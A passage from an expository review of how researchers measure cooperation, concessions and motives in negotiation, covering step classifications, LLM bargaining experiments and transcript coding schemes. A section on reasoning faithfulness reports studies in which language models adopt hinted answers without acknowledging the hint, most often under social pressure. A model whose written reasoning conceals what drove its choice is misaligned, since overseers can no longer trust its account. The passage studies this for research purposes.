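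Turner considers players to be cooperating when they keep to the baseline even though one of them could gain by defecting. On this view, A would cooperate just by repeating the even split, because it could have asked for the whole price. Hindriks and colleagues, however, count a repeated offer against the party that makes it.

### Counting steps across a negotiation

They do this in a ratio that summarises all of a party's steps. The share of a class is the number of steps in it divided by all of that party's steps, and the ratio is:

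sensitivity to the other side's behaviour = (fortunate + nice + concession) / (selfish + unfortunate + silent)

A party with a ratio above 1 mostly makes steps that favour the other side, or at least do it no harm. If a party makes no selfish, unfortunate or silent steps, Hindriks and colleagues set the ratio to infinity.

| Party | Steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A in the question dialogue | 2 fortunate | infinite |
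| B in the question dialogue | none | no score |
| A in the threat dialogue | 1 silent, 1 concession | 1 |
| B in the threat dialogue | 1 concession | infinite |

In the threat dialogue, B threatens twice to leave but still gets the highest possible score, which is based on a single step. In the question dialogue, B's questions lead to the best deal, but B gets no score because it makes no offers. Hindriks and colleagues recommend averaging over several negotiations, which would make the score depend less on any single step but still wouldn't credit B's questions.

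The ratio also ignores the size of concessions, so a party can earn a high score by conceding only one point at a time. Hindriks and colleagues therefore add up and average the payoff changes within each class. In the threat dialogue, A gives up 30 points when it concedes and B gives up 15. They would take this as a sign that A is conceding faster than B.

Adding up a party's steps of every class is less useful, because the total depends only on the first and last offers. A's shared changes add up to +20 in both dialogues, while its opposed changes add up to 0 in the question dialogue and −50 in the threat dialogue. The −50 makes A look generous only because A began by demanding everything.

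Hindriks and colleagues also measure how well a party's offers fit the other side's preferences. They calculate each offer's shortfall, which is how much more the other side could have received without any loss to the party making the offer. A's even split has a large shortfall of 28.6 points. Over A's three offers in the question dialogue, the average shortfall is about 14. In the threat dialogue it is 0 for both agents, even when they demand everything, because all their offers are on the Pareto frontier.

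Researchers need to know what an agent would score by chance to interpret these numbers. Hindriks and colleagues included an agent that makes random offers. They point out that even this agent can reach a good deal close to the frontier if its opponent bargains sensibly, so an outcome score would reflect the opponent's bargaining rather than its own. They expected about 25% of its steps to fall into each of the fortunate, unfortunate, selfish and concession classes.

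That expectation suits payoffs that are unrelated to each other. When payoffs conflict, more random steps are selfish or concessions:

| Class | Unrelated payoffs | Running example | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortunate | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| Unfortunate | 25% | 12% | 0% |
| Selfish | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| Concession | 25% | 38% | 50% |

In the running example, an agent that conceded in 38% of its steps would therefore be conceding no more often than chance. The ratio is 1 in all three columns, so it is easier to compare across situations than the share of any single class.

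### People bargaining with a robot

*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) applies the six classes to real conversations. Sixty-six university students negotiated aloud with a small humanoid robot over the destination, accommodation, activities and season of a holiday they would have to take with a stranger. A screen showed the students what each offer was worth to them, but they did not know the robot's preferences.

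Each student negotiated with the robot twice. In one session, the robot read the student's facial expressions with a fixed model, and in the other, it used a model that kept adapting to that student's face. The table gives the average share of the students' steps that fell into each class.

| Class | Fixed model | Adapting model |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | 28% | 37% |
| Fortunate | 18% | 15% |
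| Nice | 4% | 4% |
| Selfish | 23% | 19% |
| Unfortunate | 21% | 21% |
| Silent | 6% | 4% |

Using these averages, the sensitivity ratio rises from 1.0 to about 1.3, so the students appear to have become more accommodating, but the evidence is fragile. The increase in concessions is statistically significant when Keskin and colleagues correct for their four main outcomes (p = 0.040), but not when they correct for comparing all six classes (p = 0.08). In the first sessions alone, the concession rates were 39% with the adapting model and 35% with the fixed one, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the overall gap came from students who met the fixed model second, whose concession rate fell to 22% in that session.

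It's also unclear what the extra concessions achieved. The robot's average payoff rose from 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers found no sign that the students' concessions explained the increase. The students' own payoffs barely changed. Keskin and colleagues note that more frequent concessions could reflect persuasion or adaptation to the robot's bargaining stance, and that researchers can't tell these from cooperation by the rate alone.

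In both conditions, about a fifth of the students' steps were unfortunate, not far below the 25% that Hindriks and colleagues expected from random offers. A fair comparison would need the random baseline for these payoffs. Still, the figure suggests that the students often had little idea of the robot's preferences.

The robot also used the classes while it negotiated. It tracked how often the student's steps changed class after its own did. The more responsive the student seemed, the more weight the robot put on the student's facial expressions and the less on the student's offers. The student's real payoffs were private, so the robot had to classify steps using an estimate of them.

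### Following one side's demands

Other measures track only what a party asks for itself. *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2011) defines a concession rate based on the lowest payoff a party demanded. The rate is 0 if the party never asked for less than its best deal, and 1 if it went down to the payoff it would get from the other side's favourite deal. Unlike a payoff, the rate is still informative when talks collapse, because it doesn't depend on reaching a deal.

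Baarslag and colleagues ran 13 software agents against two simple opponents, one that never conceded and one that conceded steadily. The results show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on its opponent:

| Agent | Concession rate against steady conceder | Concession rate against hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 |
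| Random offers | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Simple Nice Tit for Tat, which tries to copy its opponent's last step, conceded to the conceder and stood firm against the hardliner. Yushu exploited the conceder and gave in to the hardliner. The average over both opponents is about 0.22 for Simple Nice Tit for Tat and 0.53 for Yushu, but this does not show that the two agents respond to their opponents in opposite ways.

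Baarslag and colleagues treat the rate as a measure of cooperativeness and describe the agent that makes random offers as one of the most cooperative strategies possible. It scores highly because, given enough time, it will make an offer that is terrible for itself. Its sensitivity ratio would be about 1, which seems to better describe an agent that ignores everyone's payoffs.

The running example shows the same weakness. If A moves from the even split to giving away all of the price, its payoff falls to 35 and its concession rate is 0.65. If it gives away all of delivery instead, which wastes points, its payoff falls to 15 and its rate is 0.85, so the wasteful concession is scored as more cooperative.

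Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fit a curve to each side's price offers, where x is the turn and y is the price:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh is S-shaped, so the curve can start level, move and then level off. The parameter a is the pace, b is half the total distance the party moves, c sets the turn at which the price moves fastest, and d is the price in the middle of the curve. Earlier models used a single exponent to show whether concessions came early or late, so they couldn't describe a negotiator who stands firm, gives way and then stands firm again.

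Shah and colleagues summarise the curve with two numbers. Burstiness reflects the peak speed of concession. It multiplies a and b after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 across all the fitted negotiations, so a negotiation's score can change when researchers add others to the dataset. The concession-rigidity index is:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T)

Here T is the number of rounds, and 1.32/|a| is the length of the period in which the price moves fastest. In a six-round negotiation, a pace of 1 gives a rigidity of 0.78, so most of the movement happens in a short burst, while a pace of 0.3 gives 0.27 and the concessions are spread out. Shah and colleagues say rigidity lies between 0 and 1, but the formula gives negative values when |a|T is below 1.32.

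They used both measures to compare people with four small OpenAI models haggling over a house. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Each model played 100 negotiations against itself, and the human data came from an earlier study. These are the results for negotiations in ordinary language:

| Negotiators | Median price | Burstiness (buyer, seller) | Rigidity (buyer, seller) |
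|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18, 0.47 | 0.008, 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29, 0.49 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.11, 0.56 |

People typically met in the middle, while the models' prices favoured the buyer. When the negotiators could exchange only numbers, no median price changed by more than $500. Shah and colleagues conclude that people adapt to the situation while the models aim for fixed points. They found further support for this by varying which side had more bargaining power. When given background information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $233,800 or more in all six scenarios, including the one with a strong buyer.

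However, $225,000 was the target price in the buyers' instructions for the power scenarios, so buyers that kept offering that amount may have been following instructions rather than failing to adapt. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

The rigidity scores are also hard to interpret, because a nearly flat curve and steady concessions can both produce a low score. GPT-4.1-mini scored near zero as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues read as a sign of over-compliance. But it typically bought at the lowest price the seller could accept, capturing the whole $10,000 at stake. Its fitted curves were also centred on $225,000, which suggests that it hardly moved.

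Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues describe the index as the share of turns in which an agent doesn't concede. By that definition, a buyer who never conceded would score 1. The talks lasted only five or six turns on average, which is very little data for fitting a curve with four parameters.

Even with plenty of data, a price curve couldn't show whether a step increased the joint gain. As long as the price stays within the range both sides can accept, every dollar the seller gives up goes to the buyer, so the shared change is always zero. Plotting A's own payoff instead would mislead in the running example. In the question dialogue, A's demands rise from 50 to 60 to 70, so A seems to be getting greedier, although B gains just as much. In the threat dialogue, A's demands stay at 100 and then fall to 70, so A looks like the one making concessions.

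### Finding the offers and the payoffs

All these methods assume that the researcher knows what each party offered. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of identifying offers in free text as a measurement problem. A price in a message might be a binding offer, a hypothetical suggestion or a reference to the market.

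Offers on contracts with several issues are also harder to score because people often mention only the part they want to change. Suppose A proposes the even split, then says B can have the whole price. If the researcher assumes A still wants only half of delivery, the step counts as a concession. If the researcher assumes A expects all of delivery in return, it counts as fortunate.

Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by separating offers from conversation. Their agents make, accept and reject offers through structured commands that software can read, and send ordinary messages through a different command. This let the researchers score 15,000 negotiations among five models without anyone having to interpret the text. To measure concessions, they calculate how much of its remaining room a party gives up each round. For a seller with a minimum price s who lowers its offer from p₁ to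 p₂:

concession rate = (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − s)

If a seller's minimum is $225,000, lowering its price from $235,000 to $230,000 gives up half of its remaining room. Lowering it again to $227,500 gives up half of what is left.

In their tournament, the buyer that conceded most readily captured the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. When a mutually beneficial price exists, the parties realise the whole joint gain by agreeing on any such price. The accommodating buyer's concessions were therefore associated with less joint gain, although the comparison doesn't show that they caused the missed deals.

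Structured offers don't show what an offer is worth. Bergemann and colleagues let agents attach a side offer to a price and encourage them in the instructions to explore bonuses and bundles. But the payoff formulas count only the price, so an agent would get no credit for finding an extra that the other side values.

Outside a laboratory, the researcher usually has to estimate at least one side's payoffs, and a wrong estimate can put a step in the wrong class. Suppose a researcher knows A's table and assumes that B has the same priorities. When A moves from the even split to the best joint deal, B's payoff rises from 50 to 70, but the researcher would estimate that it falls from 50 to 30 and label the most useful step in the example selfish.

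Some turns would have no score even with perfect payoff tables and clearly marked offers. A party's first offer has no class, however extreme it is, because that party has made no earlier offer to compare it with. In three of the sessions that Keskin and colleagues recorded, the robot made only one offer, so it had no steps to classify. In the question dialogue, B asks at turn 4 whether A could give up the rest of the price in exchange for the rest of delivery. They eventually agree to that deal, but because B phrases it as a question, A is credited with the fortunate step for offering it one turn later.

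## The beliefs and motives behind a concession

Even when every offer is clearly marked and both payoff tables are known, a step doesn't reveal its purpose. Suppose A has proposed the even split and now offers B all of the price, while still asking for half of delivery. This concession costs A 15 points and gives B 35. At least four explanations fit those numbers:

- **Half of a trade.** A has worked out that B cares about price, and expects B to give up delivery in return.
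- **A surrender.** B has threatened to leave, and A is giving way.
- **A misreading.** A assumes that B has the same priorities as A. It therefore thinks the offer is worth 15 points to B, when it is really worth 35, and will ask for too little in return.
- **A lure.** A hopes that B will respond by giving up delivery, and then plans to reopen the price.

The payoff changes are the same in every case. A's later moves might show which explanation is right, but there are none if B accepts immediately.

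Anyone who defines cooperation by motive must decide which motives count. On a strict definition, A cooperates only if it values B's payoff for its own sake. On a looser one, A only has to aim for a deal that serves both sides, even if it does so because that deal serves A best. The trade meets the looser definition but may fail the strict one. The surrender and the lure fail both, although the offer adds 20 points to the joint gain whatever A's motive. The misreading is an error in A's beliefs that could accompany any motive, so a researcher needs separate evidence about what A believed and what A wanted.

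### A car purchase with ten terms

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, by Cosentino and colleagues, examines how agents' beliefs about the other side relate to their concessions. A buyer and a seller, both run on the language model Qwen3-235B, negotiated a contract for a car. The ten terms were price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each agent's payoff was a weighted sum over these terms, with new random weights in every trial. The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 1 was the agent's ideal contract and 0 was the value of walking away, which they set equal to the value of the worst contract the agent was permitted to sign. Almost any deal was therefore better than none.

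The researchers ran 100 trials in each of four conditions, in which neither side, only the buyer, only the seller, or both sides knew the other's preferences. An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice to demand something in return for every concession and to offer just enough for the other side to accept. But the researchers also stressed to all agents that reaching a deal was important. They recorded the reasoning each agent wrote before making an offer. They also repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

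They then calculated two numbers for each new offer. The first, c, measures movement towards what the agent believes its partner wants:

c = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms the agent mentions when reasoning about its partner

Here Δ is the change in a term since the agent's previous offer, and d is +1 if the agent believes its partner wants the term to go up and −1 if it believes its partner wants it to go down. The second number, g, measures whether the agent gained on its own priorities in the same step:

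g = (1/K) × sum of (sign of the agent's weight × Δ) over the agent's K most important terms

Cosentino and colleagues consider an agent strategically rational if it concedes what its partner values (c > 0) while gaining on its own priorities (g > 0).

Suppose that in one turn of the running example, A moves from the even split to the best joint deal. A's share of the price falls from 0.5 to 0 and its share of delivery rises from 0.5 to 1. If A's reasoning mentions only that B wants a larger share of the price, then d = −1 and Δ = −0.5 for A's share, so c = 0.5. If we count only A's top priority, delivery, then g = 0.5 and the turn passes the test.

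If we count both issues, however, g = (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0, and the most useful step in the example looks like an uncompensated concession, because g measures how far each term moved but not how much the agent cares about it. The table compares this turn with two others that start from the even split.

| A's new offer | What A believes B wants | c | g (delivery only) | g (both issues) | Change for A, B |
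|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gets the price, A gets delivery | Price | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +20, +20 |
| B gets the price, delivery stays even | Price | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −15, +35 |
| B gets delivery, price stays even | Delivery | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −35, +15 |

In the last row, A misreads B, but c is the same as in the other two rows because it is based on A's belief about B, not B's real payoffs. c also depends on what A writes down. If A gave B the whole price but mentioned only the risk of a walkout in its reasoning, c would be 0. A generous agent that writes little about its partner would seem less accommodating than an equally generous one that writes a lot.

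### What the informed agents did

The agents' payoffs changed little when they learned each other's preferences, and the informed side wasn't the one that gained most.

| Who was informed | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

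Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's payoff by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. The evidence that informed sellers failed to benefit is much stronger than the evidence that the information hurt them.

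Even the buyer's gain may disappear once breakdowns are counted. The payoffs in the paper's second experiment are averages over completed deals. If the same is true here, counting each breakdown as 0 would give the buyer 0.56 when only the seller is informed and 0.57 when neither is. But the increase in breakdowns could be due to chance, and it didn't occur with DeepSeek-R1, where the buyer would still gain after this correction.

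Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the sellers' results. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model extract each agent's beliefs from its reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it identified one of the partner's five most important preferences and its direction. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers' accuracy exceeded 0.7, while informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. Uninformed agents also did better than chance. But informed agents had the answers in their instructions, so their accuracy shows that they brought up the right facts, and is weaker evidence that they could have inferred them.

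The agents also acted on these beliefs. Sellers tended to make offers that suited what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers tended to withhold what they thought the seller wanted. When agents moved towards their partner, g was typically near zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side usually got the least in return for its concessions. DeepSeek-R1 sellers also conceded without gaining on their own priorities. DeepSeek-R1 buyers were more accommodating than Qwen buyers, and in one condition they gained slightly while conceding.

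An agent can bargain well and still have a negative g. Its total g, like the total of its payoff changes, depends only on its first and last offers, so an agent that opens by demanding everything will have a negative total if it gives way at all. The comparisons between informed and uninformed agents are more useful than the sign of g alone.

The final contracts are separate evidence that sellers gave too much away. When the two sides preferred different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior sold at almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000. Final prices were strongly related to the first price either side proposed and only weakly to how important price was to either agent.

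Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the agents to trade. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the average distance from the Pareto frontier was 0.053 without these plans and 0.058 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. The share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The plans didn't bring uninformed agents closer to the frontier either.

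One transcript shows how two sensible plans can clash. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering to include accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000, which undid the trade the buyer had proposed.

### Cooperation, weakness or agreeableness

A turn with c above zero and g at or below zero can serve both sides, though it could also be a failure to bargain. If A gives B the whole price and gets nothing back, the joint gain still rises. Something similar may have happened in the car negotiations. When both sides were informed, the sum of their payoffs rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and in the second experiment informed agents' deals were closer to the frontier than those of uninformed agents. A concession that lowers an agent's payoff a little and raises its partner's a lot is useful to the pair even if the partner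 never concedes anything in return.

Such concessions are less useful to whoever the agent represents. The informed sellers were told not to give anything away for free, so by that standard their concessions were a weakness. Cosentino and colleagues go further and say that a strategic agent would choose the best deal for itself that its partner would still accept. In the running example, that means 100 for A and almost nothing for B. Requiring g to be above zero is less extreme, but it still assumes that a good negotiator never concedes without getting something in return immediately. That is a reasonable test of how well an agent looks after its own side, but as a test of cooperation it would count generosity as failure.

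Developers train chat models to be helpful, which may have made these models agreeable, but the experiments don't isolate this explanation. A general habit of pleasing others should appear in both roles, yet Qwen accommodated its partner as a seller and withheld as a buyer. Perhaps the model has learned that salespeople try to please customers. A better test would compare versions of the same model before and after helpfulness training, in both roles.

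The negotiation procedure may also have encouraged accommodation. Agents were told to list only the terms they wanted to change, and the software filled in the rest from the other side's latest offer. An agent that argued only about the price would accept the other side's interior by default. If the researchers calculated c and g from the completed offers, some of the apparent concessions could be terms the agent never decided to give up.

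Both measures also cover only one step, but the other party may reciprocate later. Suppose A gives B the whole price, B offers all of delivery in reply, and A includes it in its next offer. The first step has c = 0.5 and g = 0 if we count only delivery, so A's concession looks unreciprocated. B's concession appears as g = 0.5 in A's next step, when c may be 0. If A accepts B's reply, B's concession never appears in g, because g covers only A's offers.

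A researcher could look for repayment over several turns, but would have to decide how long to wait and which concession each later gain repays. The final contracts partly address this problem because they include everything the sellers eventually received. They show that sellers weren't repaid in price for giving up their preferred model or interior, though they could have been repaid through other terms.

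### The reasons that models give

The measures c and g use an agent's written reasoning to find out what it believes. Researchers can also use that reasoning to study why the agent acted as it did. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, games where each player is tempted to act selfishly although everyone does better if all cooperate. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

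The researchers had GPT-5.2 check the models' reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. It could select as many as it found. The list includes:

- maximising one's own payoff
- playing an equilibrium strategy, meaning the best response to what rational players would do
- maximising everyone's total payoff
- reducing inequality
- reciprocity
- influencing what others do later
- trust
- wanting to beat the other player
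- avoiding risk

Recent models almost always defected without added incentives to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues added arrangements designed to make cooperation worthwhile, such as contracts under which players pay each other depending on how they act. The average score rose from 0.07 with no such arrangement to 0.80 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The most common reasons for cooperating were the player's own payoff and equilibrium play.

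The strict definition of a cooperative motive would therefore exclude most of this cooperation. A model that defects without a contract and cooperates with one may be pursuing its own points both times, with no change in motive. In the classification, models almost never mentioned wanting to beat the other player, so their defections don't appear to come from treating the game as zero-sum. This can be hard to tell from the payoffs alone, because an agent that wants more points for itself can look the same as one that wants the other side to have fewer.

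The stated reasons also varied with the setting. In games where players met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, they mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their reasoning. Players occasionally cited reciprocity when they met the same partners repeatedly, but not when partners changed.

This evidence is a limited guide to motive. The models were told to maximise their own points, so they may have been restating their task. GPT-5.2 was also one of the six players, so it judged some of its own reasoning. Because one answer could receive several labels, the results don't show which reason led to the action.

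The 15 categories would identify some explanations for A's concession in the running example better than others. A surrender would probably count as avoiding risk, but an honest offer to trade and a lure could both count as trying to influence what B does later. The misreading fits none of the categories, since the closest one covers misunderstanding the rules, not the other player.

### Whether the reasons drive the choice

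A stated reason is evidence of motive only if it influenced the choice. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that contains the relevant information from reasoning that the model relies on. For example, A could describe B's priorities correctly and then choose its offer without using that description.

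Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested how often models' reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. He gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 90%.

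The models were least open about social pressure. They acknowledged the hint 36% of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen that answer before, and 54% when it was a claim that an expert believed the answer, compared with 79% when it came from unauthorised access to the answers. Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from bargaining, but the pattern is a concern for anyone trying to identify when a model has given in to pressure, because a model that gives in to a pushy counterpart might write that the offer seemed fair.

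Young's rates also depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 83%. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1, which Cosentino and colleagues used in their replication, acknowledged hints 75% of the time, compared with 39% in an earlier study. Young's hints were more explicit, and Young also suggests that the model or the standard for acknowledgment may have changed.

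Private reasoning may still be more informative than what a model tells others. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers.

Researchers studying negotiation also have to check whether an agent's offer follows from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied this in poker, where software can calculate a reasonable action for each decision. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to state its decision on a separate line, it contradicted its own conclusion 0.7% of the time. A simple program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" had put the figure at 26%, because it often picked up options that the model mentioned and then rejected.

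A language model reading the text, as in the car study, should make fewer such mistakes, but Wang's result shows how an error in extracting an agent's belief can look like the agent's failure to act on it. Asking agents to state their beliefs and intended trades in a fixed format would reduce the problem but might change how they negotiate.

Wang did find a gap earlier in the process, where Haiku's decisions often didn't follow from its own estimates and the rule it had just stated. In 99.5% of these 218 mismatches, Haiku played more cautiously than the rule required. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Similar caution might explain some concessions made for nothing in return, since an agent trying to avoid a breakdown may give way even when it has concluded that it should ask for something back. Nobody has shown that the poker result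 carries over to bargaining, but it would be easy to test whether the same instruction helps there.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict hidden features of a game from a language model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the language model's own answers about those features. Acting optimally on the probes' predictions would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. This supports the view of Cosentino and colleagues that models fail to use what they know, although the games were not negotiations. The probes also measured only beliefs about the game, so they don't show what a model was trying to achieve.

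*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) treats a model's private reasoning as a record of the considerations it presented as relevant before choosing, without claiming that the record reveals hidden mental states. The record is more convincing when a change in the game shifts both the reasoning and the behaviour in the expected direction. Reasoning may also be more reliable on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and other research that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

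Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the conversation. *Position* (2026) describes a method that alters the factors a model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. For A's concession, each explanation suggests a different test:

| Explanation | Change to the conversation | What A should do |
|---|---|---|
| Half of a trade | B refuses to give up any delivery | Withdraw the offer of the whole price |
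| Surrender | B never threatens to leave | Keep to the even split |
| Misreading | A sees B's payoff table first | Ask for more in return |
| Lure | B gives up delivery immediately | Reopen the price |

A researcher would have to run each version many times, because a model can respond differently to the same conversation. A might also concede both to get a trade and to prevent a walkout, in which case removing B's threat would make the concession less common without eliminating it.

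## Classifying what the parties say

Researchers can only infer an agent's motives, but they can read its words directly. Under a definition based on wording, a move is cooperative if it is the kind of remark that helps two sides solve a problem together, such as asking what the other side needs, and competitive if it is the kind that puts pressure on the other side, such as a threat. Researchers apply this definition by coding the transcript, which means dividing it into pieces and giving each a label from a fixed list. They don't need payoff tables, so they can code real negotiations as well as laboratory ones. They can also label turns that contain no offer, which the step classes ignore, such as B's questions in the question dialogue.

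Counting particular words can't replace coding each remark by what it does, because a polite sentence can still be a threat. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared disputes between people with disputes between copies of four language models. Of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed most from people in its use of words connected with themes such as power, politeness and affiliation, but it was the closest to people in how often it made proposals, stated facts, issued threats and so on.

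### How people code a transcript

The first decision is how large a piece of text should get a label. Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts*, compare three units:

- **A speaking turn** is easy to identify, but a long one can do several things at once.
- **A sentence** is easier to label, but in transcribed speech its boundaries depend on where the transcriber put the full stops.
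- **A thought unit** is a sentence, or part of one, that expresses a single idea. It is easier to label than a turn, but dividing a transcript into thought units reliably takes people almost as long as the coding itself.

The choice of unit can change the result. At turn 4 of the threat dialogue, B makes a concession but also gives an ultimatum and threatens to leave. A coder who works with thought units would find one cooperative remark and two competitive ones. A coder who must give the whole turn one label needs a dominance rule, which sets the label that takes priority when several apply. The turn is cooperative if concessions outrank threats and competitive if they don't. Some researchers let coders record several labels and choose among them later, depending on the research question.

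Smaller units don't remove all the ambiguity. *Breaking down negotiations* (Kichukov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, coded 20 games in which pairs of players traded coloured chips. One player said a black tile would be enough, but the other player presumably wouldn't give it up. Kichukov thought this remark was an offer, an argument, a statement of position and a statement of preference all at once. Other players made offers as jokes, knowing their partner would refuse.

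Researchers then write a manual with a definition and examples for each category, and train coders until they all apply it the same way. Coding hundreds or thousands of units can take months, and coders get tired and their use of the categories can drift. Friedman and colleagues warn that a team can reach high agreement after repeated training but fail to maintain it, so it makes sense to check agreement throughout a project. Rare categories are a particular problem, and Friedman and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb that the transcripts used to develop a scheme should contain at least five natural examples of each code.

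### Cohen's kappa

To check agreement, two coders label the same material separately. Suppose they label 100 thought units and get these counts:

| | Second coder: cooperative | Second coder: neutral | Second coder: competitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: cooperative | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| First coder: neutral | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| First coder: competitive | 5 | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

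The coders agree on 40 + 20 + 11 = 71 units, but they would agree on some units even if they were guessing. If each used the labels at random in the proportions shown, the expected agreement would be:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance, as a share of the largest possible improvement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

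kappa = (0.71 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.53

An overall kappa can hide poor agreement on the category that matters most. Each coder labeled 20 units competitive, but they had only 11 in common. If we merge the other two categories, the coders agree on 82 units and chance agreement is 0.68, so kappa falls to 0.44. Rare labels widen the gap between raw agreement and kappa. If each coder finds five threats in 100 units and only two are the same, they agree on 94 units, but kappa is just 0.37.

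Kappa in this form also treats every disagreement as equally serious. In nine of the 29 disagreements above, one coder chose cooperative and the other chose competitive, which is a worse error than confusing either with neutral. A high kappa shows only that coders apply the definitions consistently. If the manual defines every proposal as cooperative, two coders can agree perfectly while labeling a demand for everything as cooperative.

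### The main coding schemes

Communication and management researchers were coding negotiations between people decades before language models could negotiate. Friedman and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Putnam and Jones of how supporting arguments affect outcomes, and a 1993 study by Weingart and colleagues of how a cooperative orientation affects the use of threats. Researchers in this tradition often sort their codes using Walton and McKersie's distinction between integrative and distributive bargaining. They treat exchanging information about priorities as integrative, and threats or arguments for one's own position as distributive.

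Different studies used different lists of codes, which made their results hard to compare. *NegotiAct* (Jäckel, Hüffmeier and colleagues, 2024; first published online in 2022) combined 89 earlier schemes into one with 47 codes. Each unit gets only one code. Coders who applied the scheme to 18 videotaped negotiations agreed with a kappa of 0.80.

The codes fall into seven groups: information, offers, persuasion, social and emotional statements, unethical behaviour, the negotiation process, and everything else. Several codes distinguish between similar remarks. For example, information about priorities has a different code from information about positions, and an offer on one issue has a different code from an offer on several.

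But the seven groups don't divide remarks into cooperative and competitive. Threats and hostility are in the same group as lying, while criticism and stressing one's power are in the same group as encouragement. Friedman and colleagues used a shorter, 19-label version that merges threats, hostility, criticism and stressing power into "contentious communication". A researcher who wants a cooperation score from either version has to decide which labels to include.

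Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, used labels for persuasion strategies. Their participants played neighbours at a campsite who had to divide packages of food, water and firewood. The collection contains 1,030 dialogues with an average of 11.6 turns, according to Zhan and colleagues, who describe three of the labels as integrative:

- **Elicit-preference:** trying to discover what the other side wants.
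- **Coordination:** promoting mutual benefit through an explicit offer or an implicit suggestion.
- **Empathy.**

Under this scheme, B would get credit for suggesting a trade at turn 4 of the question dialogue. But to apply the coordination label strictly, a coder has to judge whether a suggestion would benefit both sides, which may be impossible without knowing their payoffs.

Some schemes have hardly any cooperative categories. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, coded 178 spoken negotiations over the price of a house, with the same price limits as in the study by Shah and colleagues. They used six labels and allowed several per turn:

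- **New offer:** a price that nobody has mentioned before.
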